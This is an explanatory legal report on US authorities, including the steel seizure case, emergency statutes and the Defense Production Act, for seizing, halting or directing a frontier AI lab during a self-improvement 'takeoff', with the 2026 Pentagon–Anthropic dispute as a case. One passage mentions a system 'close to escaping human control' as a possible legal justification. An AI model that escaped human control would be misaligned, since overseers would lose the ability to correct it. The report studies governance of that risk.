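# US legal authorities for seizing or directing a frontier AI lab in an emergency

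## What the government might demand from a leading AI lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Congress has passed no law for taking over such a company or ordering it to stop. The US government instead has older powers to mobilise industry, control exports, freeze foreign assets, keep inventions and nuclear data secret and, in a few cases, take possession of private facilities. President Trump maintains that existing laws are enough to rein in AI. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that experts reply that nobody has tested the Cold War-era laws on frontier models. Officials came close early in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use one of them against Anthropic. In June the government used export controls to take two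 models out of service.

These powers would matter most if one company pulled far ahead of the rest because its AI systems had started doing its research.

### What a takeoff lead consists of

A takeoff lead is the advantage one lab gains when its AI systems speed up its own AI research faster than rivals can follow. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case as an exercise for government planners. In the scenario, a company's models have already made its research two to three times faster, and early estimates suggest the next generation will make it ten times faster. At that speed, a lab would complete a year of ordinary progress in a little over five weeks. The scenario remains relevant. In June 2026, Anthropic published an essay on how close AI models were getting to improving themselves without human help.

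Such a lead has several parts, and a legal order that reaches one of them may miss the others.

The most obvious part of the lab to demand is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with the code and enough computing power, can run the model. Because the weights are files, the government could take a copy without depriving the lab of them. But the copy would become outdated as the lab improved its models. If the lab is moving at ten times the usual pace, a copy will be a year behind, in terms of ordinary progress, within about five weeks, unless the government can use the model to do its own research, which would require the other parts of the lab.

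The government might also demand the training code and methods, meaning the software and know-how that produce the next model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats the security of these "algorithmic secrets" as a separate problem from the security of weights. (Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide stop to frontier AI development.) The distinction also matters legally, because an order for "the model" does not obviously cover a notebook that explains how to build a better one.

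Frontier training also takes many thousands of specialised chips, which labs often rent from cloud companies, so the government can make demands of those companies too. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from mid-2026, cites public reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted US officials to a possible way around an Anthropic model's safeguards. It suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of the labs that depend on them.

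The government might also need the lab's staff to stay. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, warns in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that these organisations "are not steel foundries". A steel mill keeps its furnaces under new management, but a lab whose best researchers resign may lose what put it ahead, and an order addressed to a company does not oblige its engineers to keep working there. Resignations would matter less later in a takeoff, when the AI does more of the research. In the scenario of Wasil and colleagues, the AI could already propose experiments and write much of the code for them.

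### Five demands

A government that learned of such a lead could ask for quite different things.

1. Show us. The lab reports what it is building or lets officials test it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 demanded reports from developers of powerful models on their training runs, on who held the weights and how well the company guarded them, and on the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). An order that President Trump issued in 2026 is gentler. It sets up a voluntary 30-day route by which labs can give the government access before release.
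2. Supply us. The lab works for the government ahead of its other customers, perhaps on terms it has already refused.
3. Stop. The lab ceases to train, run or release a model, either altogether or for some group of people, such as foreigners.
4. Keep it secret. The lab may carry on working but may not publish or otherwise disclose what it has found.
5. Give it up. The lab hands over its weights, its code or working control of its systems. At the extreme the government takes possession, meaning that it takes over and runs the lab's facilities, with or without becoming their owner.

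None of the five demands would by itself give the government control of everything behind a lab's lead. An order to hand over the weights does not require the staff to stay, and an order to stop work leaves the finished model on the lab's disks. Officials who wanted all of it would have to combine several demands, probably under several laws and possibly against several companies at once.

### Where the power has to come from

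A president needs legal authority to make any of these demands binding. Justice Hugo Black wrote in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court case about President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, that the power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." The Constitution gives presidents no express emergency powers, as Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, notes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025). Presidents have increasingly claimed implied ones, but the Supreme Court has given little guidance on whether those exist or how far they go. For almost any demand on a lab, then, the practical question is which statute the government is relying on.

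Statutes, executive orders, regulations and emergency declarations do different jobs, though news reports tend to conflate them. A statute is a law that Congress passes, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president move government contracts to the front of a company's queue. An executive order is the president's written instruction to the executive branch. Executive Order 13603, for example, gave six federal agencies the power to prioritize contracts under the 1950 Act. An executive order can delegate a statutory power but cannot expand it. A regulation is a detailed rule that an agency issues under a statute, and companies have to obey it. The Commerce Department administers one under the 1950 Act, with two grades of priority, and an official could use it to place a binding order with a chip maker or, in principle, an AI lab.

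An order to a lab is only as secure as the legal authority behind it. Biden's 2023 order did not specify which part of the Defense Production Act it relied on, so the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* had to infer the section from the order's wording and later statements by the Commerce Department. A president can revoke such an order alone, as Trump did in January 2025. The Act remained in force, but as of September 2026 it was due to expire that December. The institute's short answer to whether existing powers could support a full licensing system for frontier AI was "no", but a one-off emergency order against a single lab would be much easier to defend than a permanent system.

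Declaring a national emergency lets the president use only the provisions that Congress has reserved for such emergencies, 137 of them by Goitein's count. The National Emergencies Act of 1976, which governs these declarations, gives the president no new power over any company. The reserved provisions include powers to take over communications facilities and to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. The Act's opening section, the U.S. Code's *Termination of existing declared emergencies*, ended, with two years' notice, the powers that officials held under earlier declarations. Under the Act's second title, only the president can declare a new emergency, and must immediately send the declaration to Congress and publish it. The U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by Executive order* bars the use of any emergency power until the president names the provision that contains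 it. George W. Bush's declaration three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001 listed nine sections of military and Coast Guard law. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), from August, cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law behind US sanctions. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, as presidents do, and Bush's was still in force in 2023. Congress could once end an emergency by a simple vote of both houses. The Supreme Court ruled out that method in 1983, as Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* (2024) recounts, so Congress now needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

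Two episodes from 2026 show the limits of declaring a national emergency. On December 2, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, noted that the speech changed no law because only a president can make the declaration. Even a president's declaration does not help if the statute does not grant the power. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits before imposing tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the Act does not authorize tariffs, even in an emergency. Three of the six added that emergency statutes are not exempt from the major questions doctrine, the courts' rule that an agency or president claiming vast new power needs clear authorization from Congress.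 Those three votes do not make a binding holding, but a lab's lawyers would certainly cite the passage.

Many strong powers do not require a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) distinguishes laws that stay "dormant" until a declaration from laws that are always available, and puts the Defense Production Act in the second group. A president could therefore order an AI lab to perform a contract without first declaring an emergency.

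jhallard thinks the exact wording of such laws matters less than lawyers suppose, because a government with enough at stake can rewrite them, invoke emergency powers or use eminent domain (the power to take private property for public use). Over a couple of years that may well be right, and Black's opinion in the steel case accepts that Congress can authorise a taking. But Congress is slow. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI went to a Senate committee in September 2026 and had not moved by December. During the weeks in which a takeoff lead opened up, a president would be working with whatever statutes were already in force.

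### Owning a lab and controlling one

People usually call a government takeover of a lab "nationalization," but the word covers very different arrangements. In formal nationalization, the state becomes the owner, which Ackerman (2026) calls for in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. If the government controls the company without owning it, the company keeps its shareholders and name, but officials decide what it may release, who may use its products and which work comes first.

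The Cairo Review's analysis treats formal seizure as only the "outer edge" of a continuum of government control. The important questions, in its view, are who has custody of the systems, who decides on release and access, and who has final authority. It expects Washington to increase its control in stages. The first stage is visibility through reporting and testing, which is already happening to some degree. The second is conditions, such as a government say over risky releases and limits on sharing weights. The third is integration, with classified development work and government direction of some of the lab's capacity. An outright takeover becomes a serious option only if those stages prove inadequate or a crisis occurs. The reasons are mostly practical. A lab is tied into cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals, and seizing it would raise questions about compensation, liability,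 intellectual property and the Constitution that nobody could settle quickly.

The forecast of gradual, indirect control seems sound for ordinary politics, but it makes an exception for "a truly discontinuous capability shock", and a takeoff lead would be one. The same analysis lists four triggers that could push Washington further. A takeoff lead fits the first, a model that crosses a recognised threshold in autonomous research, and could easily set off the second, officials learning of a jump in capability too late. The forecast is therefore weakest for a takeoff lead, which is when these powers would matter most.

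Government ownership of an AI lab does not automatically bring control of it. Sanders has proposed that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in the top AI firms, and Trump has shown interest. R Street, a think tank that opposes the idea, argues that both outright nationalization and "soft" equity threaten innovation and free expression. But the two differ greatly for anyone trying to obtain or stop a takeoff lead, because a 50 percent stake brings dividends and votes but does not by itself give the government a copy of the model weights. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu 2026) therefore treats spreading AI's gains and strengthening public oversight as separate aims when assessing each ownership scheme.

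### Handover and halt

The legal powers differ in whether they let the government acquire a lab's lead or stop its work. In a handover, the lab gives the government its weights, its code or working control of its systems. In a halt, the government makes the lab stop training, running or releasing a model.

A demand to give up the model is a handover, and a demand to stop work is a halt. A demand for inspection is neither, because inspectors gain knowledge but leave the systems in place, though what they learn may well prompt one of those harsher demands. A demand to supply the government with AI may or may not be a handover. If the lab runs the model on its own systems and the government is only a customer with priority, the lab keeps the weights and this is not a handover. If the order requires the lab to provide a copy of the weights to install on government machines, it is a handover,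 whatever the contract calls it.

A "keep it secret" order is at most a partial halt. Like any order that only forbids release, it leaves the lab free to go on training the model and using it in private. This is a serious gap when the concern is a takeoff lead, because the lead grows inside the company. In the scenario of Wasil and colleagues, things go wrong when the developer uses its new system for its own research, before the public has access to it. A halt that addressed that danger would also have to cover training and internal use.

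Whether a government wanted a handover or a shutdown would depend on what it feared. Barnett and Scher describe a "US National Project", in which Washington races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide, and a "Halt", a global moratorium on frontier work. Officials pursuing the race would want a handover that did not interrupt the lab's work. Officials who thought the system itself was the danger would want it shut down, and might want the weights only to lock them away. A US order halting one American lab would fall short of the global moratorium because it would leave the lab's foreign competitors free to catch up.

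## The steel seizure case and the limits of presidential power

A president who wanted to act quickly could bypass the statutes and order an official to take over a lab. President Truman seized most of the American steel industry this way in 1952, during the Korean War, and lost in the Supreme Court eight weeks later. Judges still start with that case when a president acts without Congress.

### Fifty-five days

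Justice Hugo Black set out the facts in the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In December 1951 the United Steelworkers union gave notice that it would strike when its contracts expired at the end of the month. President Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them, and the union postponed the strike. The board issued its report on March 20, 1952. The union accepted the recommended terms, but the companies refused them. On April 4 the union called a nationwide strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

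A few hours before that deadline, on April 8, Truman issued Executive Order 10340. It directed the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer made the president of each company its operating manager on behalf of the United States. The order left existing managers in their jobs and let the companies keep paying dividends, though it gave Sawyer the power to set wages and working conditions. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again on April 21, and said that it could reject the seizure. Congress took no action.

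The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30, 22 days after the seizure, a federal district judge issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks an action while the lawsuit about it continues. The court of appeals suspended the injunction the same day, so the government kept the mills during the appeal. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case on May 3, heard argument on May 12 and ruled against Truman on June 2, by six votes to three. The government gave the mills back, and the strike Truman had tried to prevent began. About 560,000 workers stayed out for 53 days and went back in late July on essentially the terms their union had proposed four months earlier.

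The government had therefore held the mills for 55 days under an order that the Court found unlawful. The steel companies got the same furnaces back. An AI lab working at ten times the usual pace would make about a year and a half of ordinary progress in that time, and a court could not undo what officials had learned from reading its code.

### Why Truman used no statute

Truman had other tools, including the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which let a president appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a court to forbid a dangerous strike for up to 80 days. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that a Republican Congress had passed that law over Truman's veto and that many people thought it anti-labor. His lawyers defended his decision not to use it by arguing that sending the dispute to the wage board had already delayed the strike for 99 days, longer than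 Taft-Hartley could have.

Truman also did not use two statutes that allowed seizures, one covering plants that failed to fill compulsory government orders and the other covering property that the government requisitioned or condemned for defense. His lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions of either statute. They called the second procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Officials facing a takeoff lead might well find every available statute too slow and cumbersome.

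Congress's refusal in 1947 to authorize seizures hurt Truman's case most. While Congress was writing the Taft-Hartley Act, the House debated an amendment that would have let the president seize any industry where a stoppage threatened public health and security. Members rejected it by more than three to one. Senator Robert Taft said Congress could pass a specific law if a real emergency came. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who voted against Truman, treated this history as equal to a written ban. In his reading, Congress had in effect told presidents "You may not seize" and asked them to come back if they needed the power. Without the 1947 vote, Truman's lawyers could have argued that Congress had never considered the matter.

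### Black's reasoning and Jackson's three categories

The government did not claim statutory authority for the seizure, so Black's opinion for the Court addressed its two constitutional arguments. The first was that Truman could seize the mills as commander in chief. The government's precedents concerned officers fighting in a theater of war, and Black declined to extend them to seizing private property at home. The second was that the president must see that the laws are faithfully executed. Black answered that this duty presupposes a law to execute. Truman's order announced a policy of his own, gave reasons for it and authorized an official to write rules under it, as a statute would. Earlier presidents might have seized businesses without authority, but in Black's view that did not take the lawmaking power away from Congress.

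This reasoning also applies when the government does not take physical possession of a lab. A presidential order to stop training that no statute authorized would also be a rule of the president's own making.

Justice Robert Jackson joined Black's opinion but also wrote his own, which later judges have relied on far more. As Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had defended the seizure of a California aircraft plant in 1941, and the dissenters quoted that defense. Jackson replied that a judge cannot accept an advocate's press statements as authority, "even if the advocate was himself." His opinion sorted presidential actions into three groups.

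1. With Congress. The president acts under an express or implied authorization. He then has all his own powers plus everything that Congress can delegate, and a seizure under a statute would enjoy "the strongest of presumptions."
2. In Congress's silence. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president has only his own powers, but there is "a zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may both have authority, or in which nobody is sure who has it. Congress's inaction may invite him to go ahead. Jackson thought that the result here would depend more on events than on legal theory.
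3. Against Congress. The president does something incompatible with what Congress has said or implied. His power is then "at its lowest ebb," because he has only his own powers minus any that Congress holds over the subject. He can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach.

The government had conceded that Congress had not authorized the seizure. Jackson then found that Congress had not been silent either, because it had already provided for seizing plants that disobey orders, for condemning property and for handling strikes that endanger the economy. Truman had followed none of these courses, so he had acted against the will of Congress. Although no statute expressly barred the president from seizing steel mills, laws that allowed seizure on certain conditions were enough to imply that he could not do it without meeting them.

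### What the justices said about emergencies

Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. He began by noting that American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea and that the Secretary of Defense had sworn that 84 percent of the national output of certain alloy steels went into military goods. The companies did not dispute these facts. Vinson reasoned that Congress had voted billions for weapons and that the president had a duty to carry out those laws, which he could not do without steel. He argued that a temporary seizure preserved the status quo until Congress could decide, much as a court suspends a ruling during an appeal. He objected that the majority's view left a president "powerless at the very moment when the need for action may be most pressing."

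Vinson also relied on history. Lincoln seized rail and telegraph lines without a statute, and Roosevelt seized three plants before Pearl Harbor. In 1944 Roosevelt also seized Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer that had defied the wartime labor board. Frankfurter found much less support in the same record. Woodrow Wilson had acted, or claimed to act, under statutes, and most of Roosevelt's early seizures followed a declaration of war or were authorized by law. Frankfurter counted three comparable cases, all between June and December 1941, and did not think three were enough to establish a tradition.

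The Court ruled against Truman six to three, but four of the nine justices accepted some inherent emergency power and two more left the question open. The four were the three dissenters and Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman because Congress had laid down procedures for this type of crisis. Clark wrote that the Constitution gives presidents "extensive authority in times of grave and imperative national emergency." Justice Harold Burton said that the strike was not comparable to "an imminent invasion or threatened attack" and declined to say what a president could do in response to either. Frankfurter did not decide whether a president could make a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it.

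Of the justices, Jackson argued hardest against an inherent presidential power to act in emergencies. The framers of the Constitution knew about emergencies, he wrote, and they suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." He pointed to Germany's Weimar constitution, which let the president suspend individual rights when public safety was at risk. Governments there used the provision more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler had the rights suspended permanently. Jackson preferred the American practice of passing emergency laws in advance and leaving them dormant until needed. In 1939 the attorney general had counted 99 such laws.

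### Jackson's scheme in later cases

The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls the concurrence "the gold standard for analyzing executive power." The center has an interest in praising its namesake, but Supreme Court decisions support the claim. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court upheld President Carter's settlement with Iran, partly because Congress had long tolerated similar deals. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), it struck down the military commissions that President George W. Bush had set up to try detainees at Guantánamo Bay, and Justice Anthony Kennedy used Jackson's framework to explain that Bush had exceeded limits set by Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court rejected Bush's order that state courts comply with an international judgment, placing it in Jackson's category of actions that conflict with the will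 of Congress.

A president has won even when acting against a statute. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court let the executive branch disregard a statute about how passports should describe people born in Jerusalem, because the Constitution gives the president alone the power to recognize foreign governments. Nobody has found a comparable exclusive power to take over American companies, and Black wrote that the power to authorize such a taking belongs to Congress.

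### The major questions doctrine

*Youngstown* deals with a president who acts without a statute. A government that cites a statute can satisfy Jackson's test and still lose under the major questions doctrine, which the Court developed decades later, if the wording is not clear enough.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling, Chief Justice John Roberts reviewed the leading cases in which the Court had rejected broad readings of statutory powers. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the justices refused to read the drug regulator's general powers as covering tobacco. A workplace safety law did not support a vaccine mandate for 84 million people (*NFIB v. OSHA*, 2022), and a power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the environmental regulator force a nationwide shift away from coal (*West Virginia v. EPA*, 2022). In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court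 held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not let the administration cancel $430 billion in loans. The wording of each law might literally have covered the claimed power, but the judges were suspicious because that power was very broad, the economic and political stakes were huge, or no earlier official had ever read the law that way.

The doctrine's weight against a president is less clear than that list suggests. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split three ways over the tariffs. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. The other three justices would have upheld the tariffs, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for them that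 in foreign affairs the doctrine should not be "a thumb on the scale against the President," as quoted in E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*. According to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), four separate opinions embraced the doctrine, each in a different way.

Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of recent Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

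### An order that seizes a lab and cites no statute

Suppose a president orders the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of a frontier lab's offices, servers, code and weights. Like Truman's order, it relies on "the authority vested in me by the Constitution and laws of the United States" and names no particular law. The order's legality then depends on whether the president has acted in Congress's silence or against its will.

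The government's best argument is that Congress has been silent on this kind of emergency. The 1947 vote was about seizing plants to stop strikes, and members rejected seizure largely to protect collective bargaining, which has nothing to do with a company whose AI is improving itself. Frankfurter also thought Congress had relied on having time to act, since shutdowns in basic industries "are not instances of spontaneous generation" and their warning signs come early enough for legislation. If a lab gained a lead in an AI takeoff, there might be only weeks of warning, and perhaps only people inside the lab would have it. Clark's opinion also helps the government, because he held presidents to the procedures that Congress had written for "the type of crisis" at hand, and Congress has written none for this type.

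The lab's lawyers would answer that Congress has repeatedly legislated on seizure. Frankfurter counted at least 16 statutes since 1916 that let the executive branch take over production, transport, communications or storage, each with limits on the time, purpose or circumstances. Congress knows how to grant this power when it wants to. The 1948 law on seizing plants that refuse government orders survives in today's Selective Service Act, so a president who ignored it would repeat Truman's mistake. The lawyers would have a harder time using Senator Sanders's stalled bill to pause advanced AI, because a bill stuck in committee is much weaker evidence than an amendment that the House debated and voted down.

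The lab has the stronger argument, in part because even if Congress has been silent, the president would still have to show that one of his own powers covers taking private property inside the country. Justice William O. Douglas gave a reason to doubt that any does. He reasoned that the Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes, and only Congress can raise the money, so only Congress can authorize the taking or approve it afterwards.

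The major questions doctrine would not apply at first, because the order cites no statute to interpret. It would become relevant once the government's lawyers looked for a statute to support the order, as they surely would. President Nixon's lawyers did this after his 1971 import surcharge. The proclamation relied on trade laws, and the government turned to the Trading with the Enemy Act only when importers sued. A lawyer defending the seizure of a lab under a Cold War law would have to explain why nobody had used it that way before. Still, the lab could not count on five votes for the doctrine itself. Roberts confined part of his reasoning to tariffs, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs," and the government would certainly describe an AI race with China as foreign affairs. Kagan and the justices who joined her could rule for the lab without the doctrine,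 by reading the statute closely.

### Would an unprecedented danger or a war change the answer?

The government could argue that a system close to escaping human control is more like the imminent invasion Burton mentioned than like a strike. It could cite *United States v. Russell* (1872), which arose from the army's use of three river steamers in the Civil War. The Court accepted that officers may take private property in "immediate and impending public danger," provided that the government pays for it. It also required the government to prove that the emergency existed. The steel companies had not contested Truman's facts, but a lab probably would contest the government's, and it would hold most of the evidence about what its system could do.

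A president could improve on Truman's position by setting an end date. Truman told Congress at once and promised to respect its wishes, but he still lost. His order was to last until the Secretary of Commerce decided that the government no longer needed the mills. An order that lapsed after, say, 14 days unless Congress voted to extend it would fit the case that Frankfurter left open, and Douglas accepted that Congress can ratify a seizure after the fact. Such an order suits a halt to training much better than a handover of model weights, because a lab can resume training when the order expires, but its loss is permanent if officials have copied the weights.

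Black, Jackson and Douglas would have rejected even that version. Douglas wrote that the Korean emergency gave the government a reason to use its powers but did not add to them, and that Congress had to decide whether to use them. Judges today could follow either group. In 2026, Roberts approvingly quoted Jackson's warning about emergencies, though only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion.

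War would help the president in some circumstances. Congress had not declared war in Korea, and the government's lawyers did not claim the powers that a declared war brings. Black did not question the precedents on commanders in the field, and Douglas distinguished wartime seizures that are part of military operations. Soldiers who secured a data center under attack would therefore have a much stronger legal position than officials who took over a lab because it was winning an AI race. Jackson would have allowed little beyond that. He found it "sinister and alarming" that a president might enlarge his power over the country's internal affairs by sending troops abroad on his own decision. He also pointed to the Third Amendment, which requires a law before the army can house soldiers in private homes, even in wartime. A declared war would be different, since only Congress can declare one. In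 both world wars Congress also passed seizure statutes, and a president who used such a statute would be acting with Congress and would not need inherent powers.

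## Ordering a lab to supply its model under the Defense Production Act

Truman lost the steel case because he acted without authority from a statute. A president who wanted a frontier lab's model today could cite Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to get Anthropic's AI on terms the company had refused.

An order that stayed within Title I would put the president in Justice Jackson's first category, acting with the authority of Congress. The legal dispute would therefore be about whether the Act covers the specific order, and an order to serve the Pentagon before other customers is very different from an order to give it a copy of the weights.

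### Three powers in one sentence

The main provision of Title I is section 4511 in the U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*. Its first sentence grants three powers.

1. Priority. The president may require a company to perform a defense contract before any of its other contracts.
2. Compelled acceptance. "For the purpose of assuring such priority," the president may require anyone he finds "capable" of performing such a contract to accept it.
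3. Allocation. The president may distribute "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he thinks necessary.

All three require the president to find that the contract or allocation is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." This finding is easy to make because the Act defines national defense broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. In 2022, after the largest maker of infant formula recalled powder from one Michigan factory, President Biden found that the shortage threatened the national defense and let the health secretary prioritize and allocate the ingredients. A lead in self-improving AI would certainly qualify too, since it is more closely connected to national defense than infant formula is.

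The president must make a stricter finding before using these powers to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market." This means finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government has no other way to meet its needs without causing real hardship in the market. The statute requires this finding only for controls on the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), treats it as a condition of every use of Title I. The Pentagon would not need the finding to order a model for its own use. An order deciding which private companies could buy access to a model might require it, but the stricter rule covers only materials, and the government could argue that a model customers reach over the internet is a service.

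Section 4511 excludes contracts of employment. The government can order a lab to work for it, but it cannot use Title I to order the lab's engineers to stay in their jobs.

Officials routinely use the priority power in defense procurement, including for software. They have used the other two much less. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, by the University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), recounts how the government rationed aluminum and copper during the Korean War. The government also redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. In January 2001, Presidents Clinton and then Bush relied partly on the Act to make gas companies keep selling to a California utility close to bankruptcy. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, has found that presidents have barely used allocation since the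 Korean War. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's view that its sweeping language is the sort government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching."

### How an order reaches a company

The president has delegated these powers through Executive Order 13603. The Commerce Department holds them for everything except food, energy, health supplies, civil transport and water, which go to other departments, so Commerce's share would include AI. Before anyone can use the powers for a program, a cabinet secretary must determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes that determination for military programs. The Pentagon then places its orders under a Commerce regulation, 15 CFR Part 700.

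A contract under this system is a rated order, which the company must perform ahead of its other work. An order rated DO takes precedence over ordinary commercial orders, and one rated DX takes precedence over both DO and ordinary orders. According to the regulations as amended in 2024 and reproduced on the trade-regulation site CustomsMobile, a company must accept every rated order unless an exception applies. It may not charge the government more than it charges for a comparable ordinary order or impose different terms. The deadline to answer is normally set in working days, but an order placed for emergency preparedness can set a much shorter one, possibly a few hours.

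The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists the grounds on which a company may refuse an order, three of which would matter to a lab.

- The buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment."
- The order is "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed."
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has sold none in the past two years.

These grounds for refusal apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce," so the Commerce Department can withdraw any of them. The defense secretary would need the commerce secretary's help to override a lab's refusal. But Commerce cannot give itself more power than Congress conferred, so a lab that lost its exemption under the regulation could still argue that the Act itself does not cover the order.

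Allocation orders leave a company less room to refuse than priority orders do. *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires a company to "accept and comply with every allocation order received." Commerce can issue three kinds. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for future rated orders. An allotment caps how much of something a company may use. A directive makes a company take or refrain from certain actions, and could be used to limit how much computing power a lab uses for training. Commerce's own policy restricts allocation to cases in which priority orders cannot meet the defense need or would badly disrupt the economy, and it calls for spreading the burden fairly among suppliers. Singling out one lab because it was ahead would fit this policy poorly. Commerce could amend the policy, but doing so during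 a dispute would look like changing the rules to win.

The criminal penalty for willfully disobeying is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress set the fine in 1950, and it is negligible to a company like Anthropic, which was valued at $380 billion in February 2026. The prison term is a more serious threat because executives could face it. The government can also ask a judge to order compliance, which would immediately bring the dispute over the Act's limits into court.

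A company is not liable for damages that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In the 1970s Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived late because the manufacturer had put Vietnam War production first. A federal appeals court held that the Act's liability protection could cover delays caused by informal government pressure as well as formal orders. A lab therefore could not argue that serving the Pentagon first would expose it to lawsuits from cloud customers.

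The Act's protection is a defense in court and does not oblige the government to cover a company's costs, the Supreme Court held in *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996). Chemical companies had made the herbicide Agent Orange to a military formula under the Act, and later paid to settle lawsuits by veterans who blamed it for their illnesses. Two of the companies asked the government to reimburse them, and the Court refused. A lab ordered to supply a model with fewer safeguards would have to consider who would pay if people were hurt.

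### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The company had refused both uses since it entered the defense market, and the Pentagon had originally agreed to those limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum directing officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts within 180 days. That language would require removing Anthropic's two exclusions.

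On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to use its software without its agreement, as Bloomberg Law reported in *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work.

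Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The deadline passed without a Pentagon order under the Act. The "massive legal fight" over the Act that Bloomberg Law had expected on the day of the deadline, in *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026), did not happen. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth carried out his other threat by moving to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which led to lawsuits.

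The two threats conflicted. As Rozenshtein pointed out before the deadline, it is hard to call a company a supply chain risk while insisting that its technology is so essential that the government must compel access to it. Once officials chose to call the company a risk, any lawyer defending an order under the Act would have had to explain away that claim. That may be why the Pentagon dropped its threat to use the Act, though it may have had other motives, including doubt about winning.

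Hegseth could have gotten what he wanted without winning the legal argument. Baker writes that a power the government might use can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation," and Rozenshtein suspected that the legal uncertainty was partly intentional. The threat did not sway the lab it targeted, but a lab that depended more on federal contracts might have given in. Nobody knows how much the threat influenced the companies that had already signed or were watching.

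The government never put its demand in a formal order, so no court had to decide what Title I covers. Officials could have asked for several different things, and the government's case is stronger for some of them than for others.

### Priority access to the existing model

The easiest order to defend would require Anthropic to sell the Pentagon the same access to Claude that other customers buy, on the same terms, but to handle the Pentagon's requests first when the servers are busy. Rozenshtein considers this authority well established. Anthropic could not easily argue that AI lies outside the Act, because the Biden administration used the Act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their models, and the priority power already covers software contracts.

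It also gives the government very little of a takeoff lead, because officials would see only the model's answers to their own questions.

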